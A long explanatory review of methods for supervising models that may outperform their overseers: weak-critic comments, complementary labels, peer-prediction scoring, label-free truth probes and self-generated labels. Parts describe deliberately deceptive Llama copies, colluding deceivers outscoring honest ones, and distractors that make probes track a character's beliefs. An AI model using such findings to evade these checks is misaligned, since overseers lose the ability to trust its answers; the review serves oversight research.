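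On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent. On IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions that a program can check, accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent. In a test with a different pair of models, the model receiving comments solved two more of 60 competition mathematics problems.

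The researchers also let the strong model try each question 16 times and counted a success if any attempt was right. By this measure, the gain on GPQA was larger, from 83.8 to 90.4 per cent. But an overseer who can't recognize the right answer gets little benefit from having it among 16 candidates.

Part of the improvement may come from revision alone. The experiments did not test the strong model revising its answer without a comment. Jin and colleagues did test revision with reused harmful comments, choosing, where possible, ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On IFEval, revision with these comments still scored 88.0 per cent over 16 attempts, compared with 77.8 per cent without revision. On GPQA, it gave no benefit, scoring 83.3 per cent compared with 83.8 per cent without revision.

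Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to make the same predictions without the critic's comments as it made with them. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so training requires an answer key even though the critic never grades anything. On GPQA questions held back from training, average accuracy rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent after six rounds, then fell to 39.3 after ten.

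### Ruling out a wrong answer

A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. Researchers call a label that names a wrong option a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels alone.

Suppose each question has K options and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in the specialist's field. A "yes" gives her an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one option, and because she chose the specialist at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

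She then counts how often the model picks the ruled-out option. Call this rate r and the model's accuracy A:

1. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option.
2. When it is wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1).
3. So r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

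With four options and a rate of 10 per cent, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 per cent. With two options, ruling one out reveals the answer, so the method adds nothing for the overseer's yes-no questions.

A complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues calculate that it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label, where K is the number of answer options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 labels for a test with four options on which the model is 70 per cent accurate, and 71 for a test with 16 options on which it is 20 per cent accurate.

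In the researchers' experiments, the estimates were usually close to the accuracy measured with ordinary labels, though they varied a lot when labels were few. On a set of medical abstracts, estimated accuracy was 68.8 per cent with complementary labels and 70.4 per cent with ordinary labels. The researchers also used the estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs did better than hand-made ones. However, no specialists took part. The researchers produced the complementary labels from the known answers, so the random-choice assumption was guaranteed to hold.

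This method could fail in several ways with real specialists. For example, they might be more willing to rule out absurd options than tempting ones, and the model probably avoids the absurd ones too. Suppose the model in the example is still wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only one in ten of its wrong answers matches the ruled-out option, instead of one in three. The model then picks the ruled-out option in 3 per cent of cases, and its estimated accuracy rises to 91 per cent. Choosing specialists at random doesn't prevent this if they say "not sure" about the tempting options and the overseer drops those cases.

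Specialists can also rule out the right answer by mistake. If they did so in 5 per cent of cases, regardless of whether the model was right, the rate would be 13 per cent and the estimate would be 61 per cent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that biased or uncertain experts and overlapping fields are problems, and point to existing variants of the method that address some of them. Questions without a fixed list of options are even harder to handle.

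Even under ideal conditions, the method estimates only overall accuracy and does not identify which answers are wrong. It also assumes that some specialist can confirm the right option for each question. Asking all K specialists would therefore reveal the true label, so the method mainly saves expert time.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Economists have long studied how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. One method, peer prediction, pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. (A related idea, searching for labels that predict one another, lets a single model label its own data.)

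Several models answer the same question. Another model, the scorer, estimates how probable each answer is, first on its own and then after reading someone else's. The score for answer A is

score(A) = sum over answers B of [log P(B | A) − log P(B)]

Suppose a scorer gives answer B a probability of 0.2 on its own and 0.5 after reading answer A. Answer A then gets a score of log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If reading A had lowered the probability to 0.1, A would have scored log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. If there are several scorers, their results are added together. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who is confused can't predict the correct solution.

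Qiu and colleagues adapt an existing theorem about incentives. It assumes that each model privately holds an answer, and that all models and scorers share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that as long as the others are honest, no model can expect a higher score by lying, and no scorer can by misstating its probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. Under a second theorem, honesty is approximately the best policy even when beliefs differ, provided the beliefs all come from the same population and there are enough models and scorers.

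In these theorems, an honest answer is the one a model privately holds, whether or not it is correct. Other equilibria can score as well as honesty. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the scorer adjusted its probabilities to match, the answers would predict each other just as well. Only outside information can resolve this orientation problem.

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and had a 135-million-parameter scorer rate them. Finally, they trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without checking which answers were correct. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

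Small scorers often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large scorer can work out much of the answer for itself, while a small one has to rely on what it reads and so penalizes misleading answers more. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger scorer tended to give wrong answers higher scores. The researchers recommend trying several scorers on tasks with known answers and keeping the best, which again assumes that the best scorer for checkable questions is also the best for uncheckable ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

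### Collusion and shared mistakes

The theorems cover the case where one model lies and the others are honest. But several copies of a model could lie in the same way, by agreement or because they had the same training. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed with three deceivers. The researchers leave a guarantee against collusion to future work.

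Mixing models from different developers should make coordinated lying harder. The method still detected deception in groups of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, so it was not just rewarding similarity between copies of one model. It also worked on a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading, without any instruction to deceive.

Honest mistakes are harder to deal with, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text. If several of them have learned the same wrong reading of a standard contract clause, each one's answer helps the scorer predict the others, so they could all score well without lying. A model that read the clause correctly might still score well if its answer helped the scorer predict the common mistake, but the theorems don't guarantee this. The scoring rewards each model for reporting what it believes, and here most of the models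 believe something false.

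## Truth probes fitted without labels

Even without trustworthy labels for the 800 hard questions, the overseer knows that true answers must be logically consistent, so the right answer to a question can't be both "yes" and "no". In 2022, Burns and colleagues used this fact to build a label-free method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Most later label-free probes either modify CCS or respond to its problems.

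### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Average all the "yes" activations and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "no" activations.
4. Use a single linear probe to turn the results into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text.
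5. Adjust the probe's weights to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

To answer a question, the finished probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

The subtraction matters because the two texts in each pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose one activation is 10 for "yes" and −10 for "no", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. True and false "yes" texts then give 11 and 9, and true and false "no" texts give −9 and −11, so a probe could separate every pair just by detecting the last word. If "yes" is right for half the questions, the "yes" texts average 10 and the "no" texts average −10. Subtracting each group's average from its own texts leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. But if "yes" were right every time, the averages would be 11 and −11, and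 the subtraction would leave 0 for every text.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes hedging and gives such a probe a loss of 0.25. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. With the values swapped, it is (0.1 − 0.1)² + 0.1² = 0.01. The loss therefore can't be used to determine which end of the direction means "true".

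Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its average accuracy across five models was 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, and 83.7 per cent for a supervised probe.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This is encouraging, but correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the outputs, so the added text may have lowered accuracy just because it was unfamiliar. The researchers did not test CCS on a model that was deliberately lying.

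### The principal-component variant

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no loss function. After removing the averages as before, they subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations for each question. They then found the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, and sorted the questions by which side of zero they fell on. In the example above, the difference is 2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". This method was right 70.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as CCS.

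Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the results are so close. Let x and y be the positions of the "yes" and "no" activations along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction, so

variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy

The squares are large when the activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds the most when x and y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The direction with the most variance therefore does well on roughly the same two criteria as CCS.

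The confidence term seems to matter more than the consistency term. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence term, and between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency term. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This suggests that CCS works largely because truth stands out strongly in the activations for these datasets. On other data, a different feature might stand out more.

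### Where labels return

These probes still need labels to determine which end of their scale means "true". Canavan and colleagues scored both orientations against the correct answers and kept the better one, as Burns and colleagues did, but used AUROC instead of accuracy.

Unlike Canavan and colleagues, Burns and colleagues chose a layer without using labels. They used the last layer by default, and for models with a separate encoder and decoder, they used whichever of the two generally gave the lower label-free loss. Laurito and colleagues used a layer three-quarters of the way through the model because probes had been more accurate around that depth in preliminary experiments. In two of Burns and colleagues' models, the label-free rule missed middle layers that did better than the last one, but they could only find that out by using labels.

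People also choose what the two texts in a pair contrast. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. For yes-no questions, this is easy and doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

Burns and colleagues' conjunction test can show, without labels, which side of a probe corresponds to true statements. It joins statements from opposite sides with "and", which should give a false statement. They also describe a version with "or", which should give a true one. Both versions depend on the model evaluating compound statements correctly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B worked better on "and" than on "or" for several topics, so "and" is probably the safer test. However, a probe that tracked some character's beliefs would also pass, because the character would reject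 the joined statement too.

Checking the probe against a few known facts would be a simpler way to choose its orientation. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote over nine independent facts will give the wrong orientation only about 2 per cent of the time. For a probe that is right 60 per cent of the time, the figure is about 27 per cent, so a weak probe needs more facts.

The greater risk is taking the facts from the wrong context. In Jayabahu's game, any number of known facts from ally trials would have confirmed an orientation that was backwards for rivals.

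An overseer could also choose the probe orientation that agrees more often with the model's own answers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) similarly uses the model's "Yes" or "No" answer to each statement, instead of outside labels, to find truth directions. The overseer would choose the wrong orientation if the model answered most of the questions falsely, which is one of the situations in which she would most want a probe.

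### Why any property satisfies the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy CCS's consistency conditions. The case for CCS had rested on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy them.

The property can be as meaningless as a coin toss. Toss a coin for each question and let h be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Now take a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

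- The first term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- The second term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two values is always 0.

The loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe outputs "yes" whenever the coin came up heads. A truth probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher loss of 0.01.

A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Any probe can be made to match any property by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on the questions where its answer disagrees with the property. If the original values were 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term is 0.01 in both cases.

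The second term does change, from 0.2² to 0.1², because the original loss depends on how close the probabilities are to 0 but not on how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proved the theorem for a corrected loss, which takes the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That minimum is 0.1 before and after the change. For any probe and any property, there is a probe for that property with the same corrected loss.

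Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Requiring the probe to be linear offers limited protection, though, because with several thousand weights and only a few hundred pairs, a linear probe could usually match even coin tosses on the pairs used to fit it. Which property it tracks depends on what training finds most easily, so salience matters.

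### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the probes find in practice. They used three language models and three of Burns and colleagues' datasets, and fitted each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the label-free methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the added words, their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent. The principal-component method sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy. Supervised probes still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer.

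Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model also represents combinations of features. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so an activation that depended only on that word would cancel out in the difference between them. But another activation might be 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The difference within a pair is then 2 for every banana review and −2 for every shed review. The average over all the "positive" texts is zero, so step 3 of CCS leaves this activation unchanged.

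Real datasets don't have random words at the end of every question, so in the second experiment the researchers added a character's opinion instead. Each prompt stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, and then that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The label-free probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

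In the third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Worked examples showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, but the prompt never gave her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched Alice's expected wrong answers on texts about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. The principal-component method mostly stayed accurate.

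This third result is the most worrying for the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's orientation using only the texts that weren't about companies. An overseer whose known facts covered only those topics would have done the same and seen no sign of a problem. But the effect was absent in the instruction-trained T5, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it in any of the three models they tried. They also found that Alice's stated opinions distracted probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

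### Choosing a better prompt

A different prompt can make truth more salient. Farquhar and colleagues used questions designed to invite common misconceptions, and found that label-free probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid myths. In a similar test by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral-7B, with a different dataset, CCS was right 66 per cent of the time with a plain prompt, 73 per cent with the literal instructions, and 76 per cent when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful "Professor Smith". A supervised probe scored 81 per cent with all three prompts, so the wording mainly affected how easily a label-free method could find the answer in the model's activations, not whether it was present.

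An overseer might reasonably start with the professor prompt, but she cannot confirm without labels that it is the best one. The prompt also encourages the model to predict what a professor would say. If professors share a misconception, a probe might detect their view even though the model represents a better answer.

### Sanity checks

Farquhar and colleagues propose testing any new method with modified prompts like these and measuring how well it predicts both the distracting feature and the truth. They also found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although only CCS is supposed to use the logical properties of truth. If a method's results closely match those of a cruder one, its special principle may contribute little to them.

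The overseer can run part of this test without ground-truth labels. If she adds "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each of her 800 hard questions, she knows which word each question received. If the probe isn't affected by the words, its answers should match them about half the time, give or take four percentage points. A match rate far from 50 per cent in either direction would show that the probe was tracking the words. But a pass rules out only the distractions she has thought of.

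### The beliefs of simulated characters

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to avoid picking up features as crude as random words, but still to fail to distinguish what a model knows from what some character believes. Predicting text from the internet requires predicting what different people would write, so a capable model probably represents many sets of beliefs. Adding more rules of logic to the loss doesn't obviously help, because a character's beliefs can satisfy those rules too. For example, a flat-earther consistently rejects the statement that the Earth is round.

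In a blog post, Collin Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since it could include the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. But a long list is not a serious obstacle in itself, because ten labels would be enough to choose among 1,000 candidates if each label ruled out half of those remaining. The overseer does need labels for questions on which the candidates disagree. She can easily separate the truth from a flat-earther's beliefs, but to separate it from the beliefs of the best human experts, she would need to know the answer to a question that those experts get wrong.

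The experiments provide only limited support for this prediction, which Farquhar and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They point out that a probe could appear to follow Alice's stated opinion just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, which would not require any representation of what Alice believes. In a talk on *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, one of the researchers suggested studying the model's internal mechanisms, in case the model represents truth in a structurally different way from other features.

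### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues addressed distracting features by changing the subtraction step. Their method, cluster normalization, works as follows:

1. Average the "yes" and "no" activations within each pair. Truth should cancel out, because one text is true and the other false, but a word that appears in both texts remains.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages. In the first experiment, this should separate the banana reviews from the shed reviews.
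3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "yes" activations from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "no" activations.
4. Fit CCS or the principal-component method as usual.

In the earlier example, the combined activation is 1 for every "positive" text in the banana cluster. Subtracting the cluster's mean reduces it to zero, so the probe can no longer use it. The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B in per cent.

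| | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |
| Principal component | 51 | 68 |
| Principal component with cluster normalization | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised probe | 94 | 85 |

The method gives a large improvement in three of the four comparisons and requires no labels or knowledge of what the distraction is. But Laurito and colleagues state that it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from a character's beliefs. It also made almost no difference to accuracy with the three prompts in the professor test. The method assumes that a pair's average contains no information about truth. If the clusters grouped questions with the same answer, subtracting their means would remove that information along with the distraction.

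Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on mathematics problems in which the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, and found no appreciable improvement. One possible reason is that the professor's answer was a different number for each problem, whereas Alice had only two possible opinions. The activations may not have formed clusters that reflected whom the professor agreed with.

### Richer consistency conditions

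Another response is to check more than one contrast at a time. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". They add "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four texts for a CCS probe to score. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

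index = (safe, yes) × (harmful, yes) + (safe, no) × (harmful, no)

where each bracket stands for the probe's score for that text. If "yes" scores 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one, and each "no" score is one minus the "yes" score, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77. This is high because the probe scores two opposed statements as true. With "yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14, the index is only 0.20.

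As a control, the researchers replaced "not" in some statements with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models that had separated safe and harmful statements coherently, which suggests that the probes were responding to negation and not just to an extra word.

The index has the same orientation problem as CCS, however. If the "yes" scores are 0.14 for the safe statement and 0.92 for the harmful one, the index is still 0.20. Sadiekh and colleagues call this case "harm-aligned", but the index alone can't show whether the model favours the harmful statement or the probe's scores are reversed.

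Schouten and Bloem offer a more useful diagnostic. They argue that consistency should be judged relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. With x and y as before, one version of their measure is

ratio = sum of (x + y)² / sum of (x² + y²)

The ratio is 0 if x and y are always exact opposites, about 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are always equal. Finding the direction with the lowest ratio is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. It also gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it.

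Across nine datasets, the new method matched CCS where CCS gave stable results, and scored between CCS's best and worst runs where it did not. On one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS scored from 49 to 90 per cent depending on its starting point, while two versions of the new method scored 82 and 73 per cent.

The eigenvalues also help to explain the instability. One eigenvalue tended to be clearly larger than the rest when CCS was reliable, but several were similar in size when it wasn't, which suggests that the pairs differed in more than one way. COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects, had two prominent directions. The researchers read the examples at each end of the first direction and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. For a host who served dinner, for instance, "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His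 guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

Without labels, an overseer could calculate the eigenvalues for her 800 questions and read the examples at each end of the leading directions. She might well recognize a direction that tracks sentiment, and if several eigenvalues were similar, she would have reason not to trust a single probe. A single large eigenvalue would be weaker evidence in a probe's favor, because it would show only that her pairs differed mainly in one respect. That respect could be whether a typical expert would agree with the answer, rather than whether the answer is true.

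## Labels the model generates for itself

A language model can also label questions directly, without a probe on its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, then trains the model on that set. An overseer could run ICM on her 800 hard answers.

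ICM's search is partly a response to the main weakness of contrast-consistent search, which is that any yes-or-no property can satisfy its consistency conditions. Labels chosen by coin toss can be perfectly consistent, but they don't help predict one another, so ICM gives them a low score. A flat-earther's beliefs do help predict one another, so ICM can still give a high score to false labels that fit together.

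### The score

Each example becomes a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". ICM scores a whole set of labels at once:

score = α × mutual predictability − inconsistencies

To calculate mutual predictability, a program takes each claim in turn and prompts the model with all the other claims and their labels. It records the log probability the model assigns to this claim's label, then adds up the results. The highest possible total is 0, which would mean the model predicts every label with certainty.

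Two claims are inconsistent if they contradict each other under rules that people write. For example, two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

The weight α starts at 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels, which they could see without knowing the correct answers.

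They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code. (Unit tests are automatic checks on a program.)
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, the model gives the same probability to every label in a set.

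| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | Mutual predictability | Inconsistencies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first two sets are consistent, but in the second, honesty ranks above lying while cheating ranks above correct code. No ordinary idea of harmlessness fits both judgements, so each label is a poor predictor of the other.

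The third set reverses every label in the first. It scores lower only because the model has already learned meanings for the words "harmless" and "True". Those meanings let ICM choose between a set of labels and its reverse, which the loss in contrast-consistent search cannot do. When Wen and colleagues started a search with only wrong labels, the final accuracy fell moderately, but the labels did not end up reversed.

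The last set gets the best score, although it contains two contradictions. A model shown "True" after all the other claims may well predict "True" again, and a penalty of 4 is small compared with a weight of 50. The search therefore has to remove contradictions directly.

### The search

There are too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so the program builds one up gradually:

1. Choose eight claims at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions as in step 4.
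2. Choose another claim. It can be one that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable after reading the other labelled claims.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent way to label the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
5. Recalculate the score. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search continues.
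6. Return to step 2.

Step 5 can reject a label even when the model gives it a high probability. Adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 50 × 0.105 = 5.3, because the logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105. The label raises the score only if it makes the existing labels predictable enough to outweigh that loss. If the score falls by the full 5.3, the program, with the published settings, keeps the label 59 per cent of the time at the first step and less than 2 per cent of the time by the thousandth.

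The eight random labels give the model examples of the task, without which it labels claims almost at random. Only eight are used because the search tends to get stuck when every claim has a random label.

### Results

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama models on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels from people or an answer key | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
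| Checking school mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | not tested |

On three of the tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels. Each of those labels was one person's opinion, while the test used the majority view of four people. Contrast-consistent search did much worse, even though Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer and orientation.

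The paper uses the blog task as its example of a task that models do better than people. Five annotators averaged about 60 per cent accuracy on a sample of 100 pairs. An overseer who trained a model on labels from such annotators would be using labels less accurate than the model's own predictions.

The errors in ICM's labels also seem to do less damage than random ones. Wen and colleagues made equally accurate sets of labels with randomly placed mistakes, and these always gave substantially worse results. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, random mistakes did the least harm. A likely reason is that ICM's mistakes are ones the model would have made anyway, so learning from them does little additional harm. For the same reason, ICM can't be expected to correct them.

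In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained from production-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't measure whether the replies were correct.

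The results for reward models are less favourable. In 2025, Anthropic announced that a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku and trained with ICM had beaten its human-supervised counterpart. The revised paper reports only a slight advantage for ICM with Claude 3.5 Haiku when people label thousands of pairs, and a disadvantage with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, the human-supervised Sonnet model reached 66 per cent while most of the others were near chance. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are better than people at the tasks. That is plausible, but in this comparison the stronger model gained more from human labels.

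### What people still supply

ICM doesn't need to be given correct answers, but people must describe the task, write the consistency rules and choose the claims. Each group of claims has to contain answers that can contradict one another.

The description works only if it names a concept that stands out to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the prompt or the poems revealed this preference. An overseer who asks for "true" answers is relying on the model's idea of truth to match her own.

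The rules matter more for some tasks than for others. Removing them made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it caused the search to almost always give every claim the same label.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested parts of ICM separately in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They compared a model with no examples in its prompt to one with many correctly labelled examples, and measured what share of the gap in performance each part closed.

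Putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt recovered between 53 and 93 per cent. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what kind of task it faces and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of correctly labelled examples. On the mathematics task, accuracy levelled off at about 61 per cent with random labels and reached about 68 per cent with correct ones.

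Formatting probably caused some of the original gap. The prompts in the ICM code ended with a space, and Llama models usually attach the space to the start of the next word. After a stray space, they tend to predict a number. For example, when "The capital of France is" ended with a space, the model continued with "1300KM from Spain" instead of "Paris". Removing the space raised accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled examples.

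The best simple method combined bootstrapping with enforced consistency:

1. Have the model label some claims with no examples.
2. Within each group of contradictory claims, trust the label with the highest confidence and change the others to fit.
3. Put eight of the labelled claims into the prompt, half marked true and half false, and have the model label a new batch.
4. Enforce consistency again, then use a larger number of these labels as examples.

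This recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. Fine-tuning the model on such labels recovered 91 to 99 per cent of the corresponding gap. The method never calculates mutual predictability, although it may raise it indirectly by predicting new labels from old ones. The version of ICM behind the Claude assistant is also quite close to bootstrapping. It repeatedly trains a model on most of the labels, relabels the rest, and resolves contradictions by keeping the most confident answer, without the accept-or-reject step.

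Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. Each ICM step rechecks all existing labels, so the compute required grows with the square of their number. ICM took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four powerful chips to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a further problem with TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues say the rule for this dataset forbids two different answers from both being true. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues describe and copied for comparison, the rule groups the answers to a question by their correct labels. Answers in the same group must get the same label, and the two groups must get opposite labels.

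For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are in the same group. If the model confidently marks London false, the rule marks Saint Petersburg false too, even if the model would have marked it true. The search only has to determine which group is true, which is one bit of information per question, because the answer key has already sorted the answers into groups. The 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that the method works without labels.

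The blog result is also weaker than it first appears. Shrivastava and colleagues found that, with their prompts, the model was already about 75 per cent accurate without examples and about 78 per cent accurate with many correctly labelled ones, which left ICM little room to improve accuracy.

### More labels, and when to stop

The match with correct labels also depends on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per task. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large sets of correct labels teach the model something new, which methods that draw out existing knowledge cannot do. They did not test ICM at this size.

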